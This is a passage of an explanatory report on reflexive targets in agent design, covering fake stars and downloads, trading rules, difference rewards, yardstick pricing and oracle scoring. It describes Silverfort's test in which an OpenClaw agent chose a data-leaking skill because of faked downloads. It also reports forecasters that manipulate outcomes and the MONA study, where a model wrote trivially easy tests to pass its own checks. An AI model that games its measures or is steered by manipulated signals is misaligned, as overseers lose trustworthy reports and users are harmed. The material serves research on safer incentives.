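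The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the operators' first response on social media had skipped the main problem, that companies could test dozens of models and hide all but the best score. The provisional label deals with luck but does not reveal the hidden scores. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and to limit private tests to, for example, three versions at a time.

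If every company tests 27 versions, all the scores rise and the order may hardly change. The testing also wastes volunteers' effort, because some of their votes go to versions that nobody will release. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to reach the top twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once.

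### Fake stars and downloads

When a website sorts software by its number of stars or downloads, that number becomes a rank, and inflating it is often cheaper than improving the software. On GitHub, where developers share code, users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Merchants sell these stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for accounts that starred one project and then went silent, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short time. The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns between July 2019 and December 2024. Some sellers use bots and others pay real people. The method detected 81 percent of the projects in one confirmed campaign and missed the rest. A few fake stars also do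 not prove that a project's owner bought them, because fake accounts star well-known projects to look normal.

Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects containing malicious software. One such project had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake. It looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. He and colleagues found that fake stars attract real attention for less than two months and then become a liability. This may discourage a company that wants lasting popularity, but a thief may need only a few days of attention.

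Agents that choose software by its star count would be easy to mislead. Suppose ten similar packages have 100 stars each and the owner of one buys 50 more. That package's share of new users rises from 10 to 14 percent if agents choose packages in proportion to their stars, and to 100 percent if every agent chooses the package with the most stars.

The security company Silverfort showed in March 2026 that this can happen with real agents. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a test on ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons called skills. The skills are for OpenClaw, the program that most Moltbook agents run on. ClawHub's search results favour skills with more downloads, and a programming error let anyone raise a skill's download count without limit. The researchers published a skill that appeared to manage email and meetings but also sent them each user's name and network domain. They then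 added more than 20,000 fake downloads, and within minutes the skill was first in its category.

Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. Some of its users worked for publicly traded companies. The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked theirs, citing the skill's high score, which depended partly on downloads. Silverfort does not report how many of the 3,900 runs happened because an agent, rather than a person, had chosen the skill. ClawHub's developers fixed the error within 24 hours of learning about it.

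As with fake plays of songs, deleting fake downloads does not undo all their effects, because the real downloads they attracted still raise the skill's rank. Even a count with no fake downloads can mislead. If a thousand copies of the same model receive similar requests and all pick the same skill, the thousand downloads reflect little more than one judgement. Silverfort recommends that agents verify who published a skill and scan its contents before installing it.

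## Choosing a target that other agents cannot drive

Silverfort advises checking who published a skill instead of trusting its download count. This replaces a number that other agents can drive up with a fact they can't change. Someone who sets a target can often make a similar replacement, and the best one is usually the result the owner wants. If the agent also needs guidance along the way, the next best choice is a schedule made in advance. Difference rewards suit agents that work on a joint result, and comparisons with peers suit agents affected by the same chance events, but both methods need more information and can fail in more ways.

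### The result the owner wants

The fund that sold 75,000 futures contracts on 6 May 2010 wanted to protect its shareholdings, and it did not need to make up 9 percent of the market's volume to do that. It could have told its algorithm to sell the contracts by four o'clock and never below a certain price. Other agents' trading cannot change the amount, the deadline or the price limit. Under the volume target, the algorithm sold faster as the price fell, but a price limit would have stopped the sales once the price went below it.

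The owner also needs a way to score the agent. Cesari and colleagues describe a measure called implementation shortfall, which André Perold proposed in 1988. For a sale, it is

shortfall = Σ x_j (P_d − p_j) + (X − Σ x_j)(P_d − P_N) + fees.

X is the amount to sell, x_j and p_j are the size and price of each sale, P_d is the price when the owner decided to sell, and P_N is the price at the end. Suppose a fund decides to sell 1,000 shares when the price is $50. Its agent sells 800 at an average of $49.50, and the price ends the day at $48. The completed sales cost the fund 800 × $0.50 = $400, and the unsold shares cost it another 200 × $2 = $400. If the score left out the unsold shares, an agent could score well by selling a few shares at a high price and keeping the rest.

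No agent can move P_d once trading has started. Many funds instead compare the agent's average price with the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which covers all trades in the period, including the agent's own. Suppose the agent pushes the price down and sells 600 shares at an average of $47, while others trade 400 at $47.50. The VWAP is then $47.20, so the agent appears to have lost only 20 cents a share, although it has lost $3 a share measured from a P_d of $50.

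In advertising, targeting the result itself can remove the loop completely. Suppose an advertiser knows what each purchase is worth to it and tells its autobidder to maximise profit (value minus payments). In a second-price auction without a tight budget, the best bid is the item's value, whatever rivals do. Bidding higher would only add items that cost more than they are worth, and bidding lower would miss profitable ones. In the earlier market with two bidders and two items, each bidder would win the item it values at $2, pay $1 and have no reason to change its bid. With return-on-spend targets, one advertiser won both items and neither made a profit.

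The drawback is fewer sales. In the earlier example, the bidder that raised its multiplier to 7/6 won items worth 15 and paid 15 for them. A bidder that maximises profit would stop at items worth 8 and pay 7 for them. An advertiser that wants to gain market share might prefer the first result.

The fund's main difficulty is that the three instructions can conflict. If the price stays below the limit all afternoon, the agent has to either sell below the limit or miss the deadline, so the fund should decide in advance which matters more. A shared deadline can also make agents sell at the same time. If ten funds tell their agents to finish by four o'clock and all ten wait for a better price, they may all have to sell in the last few minutes. Different deadlines would reduce this risk.

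An agent with an outcome target may still react to other agents if that helps it meet the target. For example, a hotel's agent that maximises profit will probably look at rivals' rates. So the owner should recalculate the loop gain after changing the target.

### A schedule fixed in advance

A seller can also divide the order up before trading starts. The simplest schedule sells equal amounts at equal intervals. In an example from Cesari and colleagues (there for a purchase), the agent trades 500 shares every 15 minutes and completes 10,000 in five hours. Another schedule follows the usual pattern of trading:

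X_i = z_i × X.

Here z_i is the share of a day's volume that normally falls in period i. If 30 percent of past trading took place in the first hour, an agent with 75,000 contracts sells 22,500 in that hour, however busy the market is today.

The table compares a constant schedule with a live 9 percent rule. The starting figure for other traders' volume is the normal volume before the Flash Crash, about 4,600 contracts a minute.

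| Others' volume per minute | Live rule: sales per minute | Live rule: time to sell 75,000 | Schedule: sales per minute | Schedule: share of total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,600 (normal) | 455 | 2 hours 45 minutes | 455 | 9% |
| 36,800 (eight times normal) | 3,640 | 21 minutes | 455 | 1.2% |
| 575 (an eighth of normal) | 57 | 22 hours | 455 | 44% |

When volume rises eightfold, the live rule sells eight times as fast, while the schedule does not change. The live rule has the advantage in the last row, where the market is nearly empty. There the schedule keeps selling at the same speed and makes up almost half of all trading, which could push the price down sharply. A schedule therefore still needs a price limit or a cap on its share of volume.

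Regular orders are also easy to predict. Cesari and colleagues explain that once other traders notice the pattern, they can move the price before the next order arrives. Randomly varying the size and timing of the orders makes this harder without changing the total.

Some schedules do react to the market. *Optimal inventory management and order book modeling* (Baradel, Bouchard and colleagues, 2018) simulates brokers that mostly post offers and wait for someone to accept them, but switch to orders that trade immediately if they fall too far behind schedule. A seller is most likely to fall behind when there are few buyers, so this rule makes it sell most aggressively when the market can absorb the least. The owner can avoid this by letting the seller fall behind by a stated amount.

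Past volume includes the trades of earlier agents, which creates a slow feedback loop. Suppose agents that follow last month's pattern make up 40 percent of trading, and everyone else does 20 percent of their trading in the last half hour. If an unusual month raises the last half hour's recorded share to 30 percent, that share is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 percent the next month and 21.6 percent the month after. The loop gain, which is the fraction of the deviation that carries over to the next month, equals the agents' share of trading, 0.4. The gain stays below one as long as other traders keep to their own pattern, because the agents move sales between hours without adding any. Each round also takes a month, so people have time to notice a problem.

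### Leaving out one's own output

A common suggestion is that an agent should subtract its own output from the number it follows. For a volume target, this only restates the rule. An agent that makes up 20 percent of all trading sells 20 of every 100 contracts, and other traders account for the remaining 80. Since 20 is a quarter of 80, the agent could equally aim for 25 percent of everyone else's volume. In general, if p is the participation rate and E is everyone else's volume, the agent's sales s are

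s = p × (E + s), and therefore s = E × p / (1 − p).

Cesari and colleagues give the same correction, 1/(1 − p), for an agent's own trades.

Now suppose several agents each sell 25 percent of everyone else's volume. As before, other traders exchange 1,000 contracts a minute among themselves. With five agents, each agent's sales must satisfy

s = 0.25 × (1,000 + 4s) = 250 + s,

which is impossible. Five agents at 20 percent of all volume had no finite answer either. If the agents use the previous minute's figures, the two versions of the rule compare as follows:

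| Agents | Loop gain at 20% of all volume | Loop gain at 25% of everyone else's | Settled sales per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 250 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No finite answer |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.25 | No finite answer |

If a single agent leaves its own sales out of its target, it stops chasing them, but several agents still count one another's sales. Sales settle at the same level whether or not agents exclude their own, and the number of agents above which sales no longer settle is also the same. Above that number, sales grow slightly faster when agents exclude their own.

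### Difference rewards

When several agents serve one owner, the owner can score each by its effect on their joint result. A difference reward is

D_i = G − G without agent i,

where G is the group's result.

Suppose a company runs ten food trucks, and an agent in each truck chooses whether to park in the town square or on a side street. A truck on the side street always earns $20. If n trucks park in the square, each earns $120 − $10n.

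| Trucks in the square | Earnings of each truck there | Difference reward of each truck there | Total for all ten trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $80 | $50 | $440 |
| 5 | $70 | $30 | $450 |
| 6 | $60 | $10 | $440 |
| 9 | $30 | −$50 | $290 |
| 10 | $20 | −$70 | $200 |

If each agent maximises its own truck's earnings, trucks keep arriving until there are nine in the square, and the company makes only $290. The sixth truck would earn $60 there but lower the earnings of the other five by $10 each, so its difference reward would be $10. Its difference reward in the side street is $20, so an agent maximising that reward keeps the truck there, and the company makes the maximum of $450.

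This works because an agent's own choice cannot change the second term, which is the group's result without that agent. With the other agents' choices held fixed, any choice that raises the agent's reward by $10 also raises the group's result by $10. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general rule that the owner can subtract any term that does not depend on the agent's own choice and still keep the reward aligned with the group's result.

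Rewarding every agent for the whole group's result would also align their interests, but each agent would find it hard to tell how much it had affected that result. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) compared the rewards in a simulation with 168 agents. Each week, every agent picked one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night's value to the group rose with attendance up to six agents, then fell as the bar became crowded.

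In a typical run, after 2,000 weeks, agents with difference rewards achieved a group result of 13.05, close to the maximum of about 13.2. Agents scored on the whole group's result reached 6.01, and agents that split each night's value equally reached 3.25. The agents scored on the group's result eventually found the best outcome, but took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the agents with difference rewards.

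The best outcome put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 together on the seventh. The group score, G, did not measure how evenly the agents shared the benefits, so the difference rewards didn't either. G has to include even sharing, or anything else, if the owner cares about it.

### When the other agents react

The calculation goes wrong if an agent's choice changes what the others do. Suppose truck A arrives first and must pay $5 to park in the square. The others then fill the square until it holds five trucks. If A goes to the square, four others join it and the company makes $445. If A goes to the side street, five others take the square and the company makes $450, so A should take the side street.

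To calculate A's reward, the company removes A and leaves the others where they were. If A is in the square, the others would make $420 without it, so A's reward is $25. If A is in the side street, they would make $430 without it, so its reward is $20. A therefore chooses the square, and the company makes $5 less than it would with A in the side street.

The company should have asked what would have happened if A had never come. Five of the other nine trucks would have used the square, and the nine would have made $430 regardless of which place A would have chosen. A's reward would then be $15 in the square and $20 in the side street, so A would correctly choose the side street. But the company can calculate this only if it knows how the other agents would react, which is often the hardest thing to find out.

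Wolpert and colleagues knew of this problem, and their proof requires the calculation to reset everything the agent's choice affects, including other agents' later actions, to a fixed value, so those actions don't have to be predicted. However, if the agent affects nearly everything, the subtracted term is nearly constant, and the reward becomes as hard to learn from as the whole group's result. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer warn that the guarantee disappears if a separately scored agent affects the others but the calculation resets only that agent. They suggest grouping agents that strongly affect each other and giving each group a shared score.

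The comparison is easier with teams of language models, because researchers can rerun the same task. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs in which one model wrote out its reasoning and the other gave the final answer. The first model's reward was the pair's result minus the result when the second model answered alone. With the main training method, this difference reward raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models tested. Results on other tests were mixed, and on one competition set, one model gained 10 points while another lost 12.5. Difference rewards also needed more computing. The researchers could not remove the second model in the same way, because there would have been no answer to score.

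Removing an agent also changes what the others read. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that this can bias the estimate by an amount that extra runs cannot reduce. The bias is the same for every message an agent might have written at that point, so it does not affect how those messages rank, but it can distort comparisons between agents. The paper's alternative is to replace one message with another that the agent could have written, then let the rest of the team continue.

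With four continuations per message, this method's rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference made from 16 continuations. Two such references correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained to predict the value of messages reached 0.29.

The method is exact, apart from sampling noise, only if the record contains everything that affects the later steps, or if the researchers can redraw the missing random parts correctly. It also takes more computation as tasks get longer and agents exchange more messages, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces the noise by giving both versions the same random events after the choice. This requires tools that return the same output each time, or stored copies of their output. A fund cannot do any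 of this in a live market, because it cannot reset other firms' agents and replay the same trading period. Difference rewards are therefore most useful when one owner controls the whole team or has a good simulation of the other agents.

### Scoring an agent against its peers

Agents often do well or badly for reasons they share. Suppose five similar shops each use a sales agent. Weather and holidays typically move every shop's weekly sales up or down by the same $10,000, and each shop's own luck moves its sales by another $3,000. An agent's sales then vary by about $10,400 for reasons unrelated to its skill. If the owner subtracts the other four shops' average sales from each agent's sales, the shared effect cancels out and the variation falls to about $3,400.

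If the shared variation were only $1,000, the same subtraction would increase the total variation from about $3,200 to $3,400, because it would add the other shops' luck while removing little shared variation. Holmstrom (1981) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that comparing agents helps only by revealing information about what each has done, and concluded that "competition per se is worthless." An owner should therefore compare an agent with peers only if they face much the same conditions.

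Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, applied comparison to local monopolies such as water companies. If a regulator sets a company's price according to its own costs, the company gains little by reducing them. Shleifer proposed a price that depends on the costs of identical companies:

price for company i = average cost of the other companies.

If the average that sets a company's price leaves out its own costs, a company that saves $1 per customer keeps the whole dollar. If its own costs made up half of the average, its price would fall by 50 cents and it would keep only the other 50. Leaving out one's own output helps here because it stops a company from being paid more when its costs rise. In the standard model, the other companies' costs change how much a company receives but not which level of cost is best for it, so there need not be a loop either.

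Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, has used a similar system since 1983. A hospital receives a flat rate for each admission, based on the national average cost of treating that type of condition (Tangerås, 2002, *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition*). The average stay fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, although some of the fall may have come before the new system. Critics feared that hospitals would discharge patients too early, since the payment did not depend on the quality of care. A 1991 review that Tangerås cites found little direct evidence of worse care.

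### How collusion defeats the comparison

If all five shops' agents make less effort and each loses $5,000 in sales, every agent's score stays the same. Water companies can similarly agree to keep their costs high, because each one's price will then be high too. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) tested this with 132 students in Groningen. Pairs of students managed two companies, one twice as large as the other, for at least 20 rounds. They could chat before choosing their costs, and their pay rewarded both profit and an easier life for managers. If they cooperated fully, both would choose a cost of 12.

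| Price that each company receives | Predicted price without collusion | Average price observed | Cases of full collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, weighted by size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43.4% |
| Simple average cost | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71.2% |
| The other company's cost | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56.1% |
| The lower of the two costs | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92.0% |

Shleifer's rule, in the third row, should have brought the price down to 1, but the average was 9.80. This was the lowest of the four, although the difference from the size-weighted average was not statistically significant. Paying the lower of the two costs gave the highest price. Under that rule, the cheaper company sets its own price, so it gains nothing by cutting its costs further.

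The students could make agreements openly and faced no fines, which made collusion easier than it would be for companies that competition authorities watch. But the simulated trading algorithms discussed earlier learned to cooperate without any messages. In *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, Chong and Huet (2006) modeled two identical companies and found that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards the one that tells the truth. A large number of peers should also make collusion harder, because a Medicare hospital would need very many others to cooperate to move the national average noticeably.

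Agents that run on the same model can make the comparison fail without colluding. If all five shops' agents waste the same amount on advertising, subtracting the average removes the shared mistake along with the shared luck. At least some of the peers should therefore use different software. An agent can also raise its relative score by harming its peers, as in the tournaments discussed earlier, so it should have no way to harm them.

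### When a reflexive target is still better

Numbers from outside the loop have disadvantages. Outcomes can be slow and noisy. If the price normally moves by 1 percent while an order runs, a fund needs about 400 orders before an average saving of 0.1 percent is twice the standard error. A platform that asks people a month later whether a video was worth their time will get few answers, and they will arrive too late to help choose tonight's videos. A fixed schedule can't adjust to news, and a four o'clock deadline for selling doesn't determine what an agent should do at eleven.

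A live number reflects recent changes, but the feedback loop exaggerates them. Suppose a festival would raise hotel rates by $50 if no hotel reacted to the average. With a loop gain of 0.1, the average eventually rises by about $56. A hotel that follows it charges about $6 too much, a smaller error than the $50 it would undercharge by keeping last month's rate. With a gain of 0.6, the average rises by $125, so a hotel that follows it charges $75 too much and would be closer to the right rate if it kept the old one. The two errors are equal at a gain of 0.5.

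This calculation assumes that last month's rate misses the whole change and that the loop has time to settle. If the old figure is usually only 10 percent out of date, the live number is better only when the gain is below about 0.09. The owner should also use the gain expected in a bad week, assuming that every agent that might plausibly join has done so.

A reflexive target is reasonable when conditions change quickly, the gain stays low even under pressure, and someone can stop the agent before an error becomes expensive. A single fund selling at 9 percent of volume in a deep, calm market may meet these conditions. Sometimes there is no alternative, as may have been true for bordeebook.

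An agent can often use a live number as information without having to match it. A selling agent told to get the best price by four o'clock can use trading volume to judge how many buyers there are, and slow down if heavy trading comes with a falling price.

| Current target | Suggested replacement | Main cost of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A share of live trading volume | A set amount by a deadline above a price limit, with a schedule from past volume if needed | Part of the order may remain unsold |
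| A rival's price plus or minus a percentage | The seller's own cost plus a margin | Slow to respond to changes in demand |
| An average return on advertising spending | Profit, with bids equal to what each item is worth | Fewer sales, and the advertiser must know what a purchase is worth |
| A portfolio matched to recent volatility | A fixed share in stocks, reviewed on a set date | Larger swings in the value of savings |
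| Clicks, viewing time or upvotes | People's later judgement of whether the content was worth their time | Slow, with few replies |
| A place in a ranking | Profit, or the result of a private test | Someone has to write the test and keep it secret |
| Downloads or stars | Checks of the publisher and the code, and a trial on the owner's own task | More work for each choice |
| The whole result of a team | A difference reward | Requires repeat runs or a model of how the others react |
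| An average that includes the agent's own costs | The average cost of many independent peers | Suitable peers may be hard to find, and they may collude |

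## Training an agent not to profit from moving its own measure

An owner who has to keep a reflexive target can still change how the agent learns from it. An agent may move its number because that raises its score, or only as a side effect of its work. The selling algorithm in the 2010 Flash Crash followed a fixed rule and had no score to raise. A recommender, however, may learn to narrow its viewers' tastes because predictable viewers raise its score. The training methods below remove the reward for moving the number. They do not prevent side effects, and they would not have changed what the selling algorithm did.

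### How training can reveal a hidden incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied agents that change the data they will later face. They call an incentive to do this "hidden" if training gives the agent no way to learn that the change benefits it. They built small test environments to find out what reveals such an incentive.

In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers this round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by one point.

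| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the training rewards only the current round, in which defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating. An agent that keeps cooperating has therefore learned to benefit from changing its own future situation, and fails the test.

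With ordinary training, agents almost always defected. Many began to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. No agent looked ahead, but selection favoured those benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation, the failure in this test, more common.

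Q-learning, a simple method that estimates each action's value from the rewards that followed it, sometimes failed even without selection. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, so it can rate cooperation as equal to or better than defection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

A company could reveal such an incentive by accident. Suppose it runs pricing agents in twenty cities, each trained only on the current day's profit, and every month it replaces the four worst with copies of the four best. An agent that happens to keep its prices high long enough to pull rivals' prices up will probably be among the best, so the company will copy it, even though nobody has changed the target. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that economic competition can select agents in a similar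 way.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. An agent that raised rivals' prices in one city would be working in another by the time the benefit arrived. In the small tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although up to 20 percent remained with ten agents and replacement after every round.

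Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where users became more interested in whatever topic they saw. It also requires copies of the environment that do not affect each other. A company might use separate cities as copies, but a fund has no equivalent because it has only one stock market.

### Scoring an agent as if it had no influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the score instead. Their method starts with a diagram of causes. One arrow runs from the agent's action to a protected quantity, such as a market price, and another runs from that quantity to the reward. A separate path runs from the action to the reward through everything else the action changes. The method scores the agent as if no influence could reach the protected quantity:

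score of action a = reward(everything else after a, protected quantity after a default action).

Suppose an agent manages 10,000 shares, which its owner values at the closing price. Just before the market closes, the agent buys 500 more at an average of $50.10, which pushes the closing price from $50.00 to $50.20. The default action is to buy nothing.

| | Ordinary score | Score with the price held at $50.00 |
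|---|---|---|
| Gain on the 10,000 shares | $2,000 | $0 |
| Gain on the 500 new shares | $50 | −$50 |
| Total | $2,050 | −$50 |

Pushing up the price raises the agent's ordinary score but lowers its path-specific score by $50. A difference reward would not help here, because it would credit the agent with the whole $2,050, all of which disappears if the agent does not buy.

The agent can still respond to changes it did not try to cause. In a toy example from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, an agent can take a long path worth 1 point or a short path worth 10, but a person blocks the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. If the score holds the person's position fixed, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a trading agent could adjust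 to a price change that it did not cause.

The hardest part is estimating what the protected quantity would have been without the agent's influence. The owner can simulate a default policy, use a rule for how the quantity normally changes, or keep the last value from before the action. The last method is the simplest but suits only quantities that change little in the meantime. The live price cannot serve as the default because it already reflects the agent's action and other agents' reactions. Over several steps, experiments alone cannot identify the effect of a single path, so the owner also needs further assumptions or a good simulation.

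Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested all three methods in a version of the news recommender simulation. Each reduced the change in users' interests, with about the same accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. Context swapping reduced the change at first, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate. A more accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, which in this simulation changed their interests more.

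Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the protected quantity is what the researchers call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They say stability is hard to prove. Market volume on the afternoon of the Flash Crash was not stable in this sense.

### Answers that count only when nobody reads them

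A forecaster can influence events through its answers alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove any benefit from this. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that only answers questions. On a few randomly chosen occasions, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

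Here o is the answer, F is the true outcome, and S is a score for accuracy, such as −(F − o)². I is 1 if the machine hides the answer and 0 if people read it. The oracle earns nothing from answers that people read, so it cannot gain by influencing its readers. Its best answer is a prediction of what would happen if nobody read that answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If investors read a forecast, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network learns to forecast 6. When investors read that forecast, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that were hidden from investors, but not for forecasts they read.

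A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle isn't rewarded for giving it, because the method sacrifices accuracy to remove the incentive to influence the outcome. Someone who wants to know how a company is doing may still prefer 6, but someone who has to plan for the actual profit needs 10.5.

The method also wastes answers. If the oracle needs 1,000 scored answers to learn a task, people have to go without 1,000 answers. Collecting them takes about 100,000 questions if 1 percent of answers are hidden, and about 10,000 if 10 percent are. A lower rate therefore makes learning slower without reducing the number of wasted answers.

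When the machine hides the oracle's answer, people also have to go without one. If they ask a second oracle each time, the first will learn to predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. And if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone still has to try the treatment, or there will be no outcome to score.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the forecast is hidden only inside the model the oracle uses to plan. This could avoid the waste, but the answers would depend on how well that model predicts a world without the forecast.

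### Honest forecasts that change events

Even a good accuracy score can reward manipulation if people read every answer. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster scores best on average by reporting its true belief, as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that honest reporting generally does not get the best score when the forecast does affect the outcome.

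In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true. Scoring each forecast by its average squared error, where lower is better, gives these results:

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Average squared error |
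|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This forecast is not quite true, and it makes the bank's ruin almost certain, but it also makes the outcome easy to predict. The two accurate forecasts, 10 and 90 percent, score equally well, so the forecaster has no scoring incentive to choose 10 percent, under which the bank would probably survive.

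Oesterheld and colleagues also measured such errors in 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which is about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The cases were random and simple, so they don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

A different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if there are only two outcomes and the owner knows how much the forecast can influence them at most. But the reward for accuracy has to vary enormously, perhaps from a few cents near a probability of one half to millions of dollars near two thirds. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

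A more practical solution is the repeated retraining described earlier, which gives a forecaster no credit for making outcomes more predictable. If the forecasts stop changing, the final forecast is performatively stable and therefore accurate. In the bank example, updates that start at 50 percent end at 10 percent, while updates that start at 70 percent end at 90 percent. The forecaster is honest in both cases, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

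A forecaster can also gain by misreporting when people use its forecasts to choose between options. Suppose a company is choosing between two products, one with a 50 percent chance of success and one with a 25 percent chance, and scores the forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the company launches the better product and the forecaster averages −0.69. If it claims that the better product has only a 20 percent chance, the company launches the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster averages −0.56.

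Hudson removes this incentive by using at least two forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each forecaster's own. The company believes the more optimistic forecast for each product. If one forecaster lies about the better product, the company still launches it, and the liar's score averages −0.22. If both lie, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth. A forecaster also no longer gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises both forecasters' scores equally.

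Hudson's proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, training with these relative scores made forecasts more accurate and improved decisions. The training also reduced manipulation that forecasters had already learned.

### A growing loop without any incentive

Honest forecasters can still push up each other's forecasts. Suppose ten services forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6 without them, each using an oracle that learns only from hidden answers. They hide their answers at different times, and investors react to the average of the forecasts they can read.

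When one service hides its oracle's answer, that answer has no effect on the profit, but investors still read the other nine. Each oracle therefore learns to predict a profit that the others have influenced. The table shows the forecasts if all ten oracles start by predicting 6 and then, in each later round, predict the previous round's profit. Investors react as strongly as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment in the first column, and twice as strongly in the second.

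| Round | Profit = 4.2 + 0.6 × average forecast | Profit = 4.2 + 1.2 × average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| Long run | 10.5 | No limit |

With the weaker reaction, the oracles settle at 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that hiding the answers was meant to avoid. With the stronger reaction, each increase is 20 percent larger than the one before. No oracle can raise its score by moving the profit, because its own answer has no effect when the machine scores it.

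The diagonal of the reflexivity matrix gives each agent's effect on its own best choice, and here every diagonal entry is zero. But each oracle still affects each of the nine others by 1.2/9, or about 0.13, so the spectral radius is 1.2. Removing an agent's influence on itself is therefore not enough to make the system settle.

In this example, the ten services could solve the problem by hiding all their answers at the same time. Every oracle would then learn to answer 6. But competing services would have to agree on when to do this, and investors would sometimes have no forecasts. Navigation apps, which Farina and Perdomo give as an example of forecasters that jointly shape commute times, would face the same difficulty. An app that hid its own forecast would still record traffic that the other apps had redirected.

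Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference value. If the services penalise distance from 6 half as heavily as forecasting errors, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the forecasts settle at 24, but the actual profit is 33. This large error remains because the penalty changes the agents' objective.

### Tests on language models

Few researchers have tested these ideas on language models. The most direct test is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a way to influence its own score. The model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second language model checked whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem.

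With ordinary training, when the model's code scored well, the model was also rewarded for its earlier choice of test cases. It learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) rewards each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The model therefore got no reward from the code score for choosing easy test cases. On average over ten training runs with each method, the model trained with MONA had a lower measured score, but its code did better on the separate tests.

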